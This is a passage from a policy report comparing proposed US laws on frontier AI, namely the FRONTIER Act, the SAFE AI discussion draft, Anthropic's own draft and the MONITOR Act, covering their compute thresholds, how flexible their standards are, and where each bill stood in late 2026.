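Congress might also write today's mistakes into law. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, warned against trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place". He supported the FRONTIER Act because verifiers could change their methods as the technology changed. However, the July text lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that bring a company under the law, but not lower them. If better training methods produced a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress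 would have to amend the law to cover it.

Anthropic's draft was more rigid than the SAFE AI draft. Under it, neither the Commerce Department nor the states could ever have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The SAFE AI draft relies on standards that CAISI can revise, which makes mistakes easier to correct but gives officials more discretion. This discretion is especially useful for addressing misalignment, because researchers are still learning which tests and precautions work.

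### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals is law. Congress never took up the Great American AI Act as a whole, and the bill's rules on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act. In mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer, Maloy. After the criticism in October, Anthropic said it would revise its own draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough".

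The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law soon afterwards, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.
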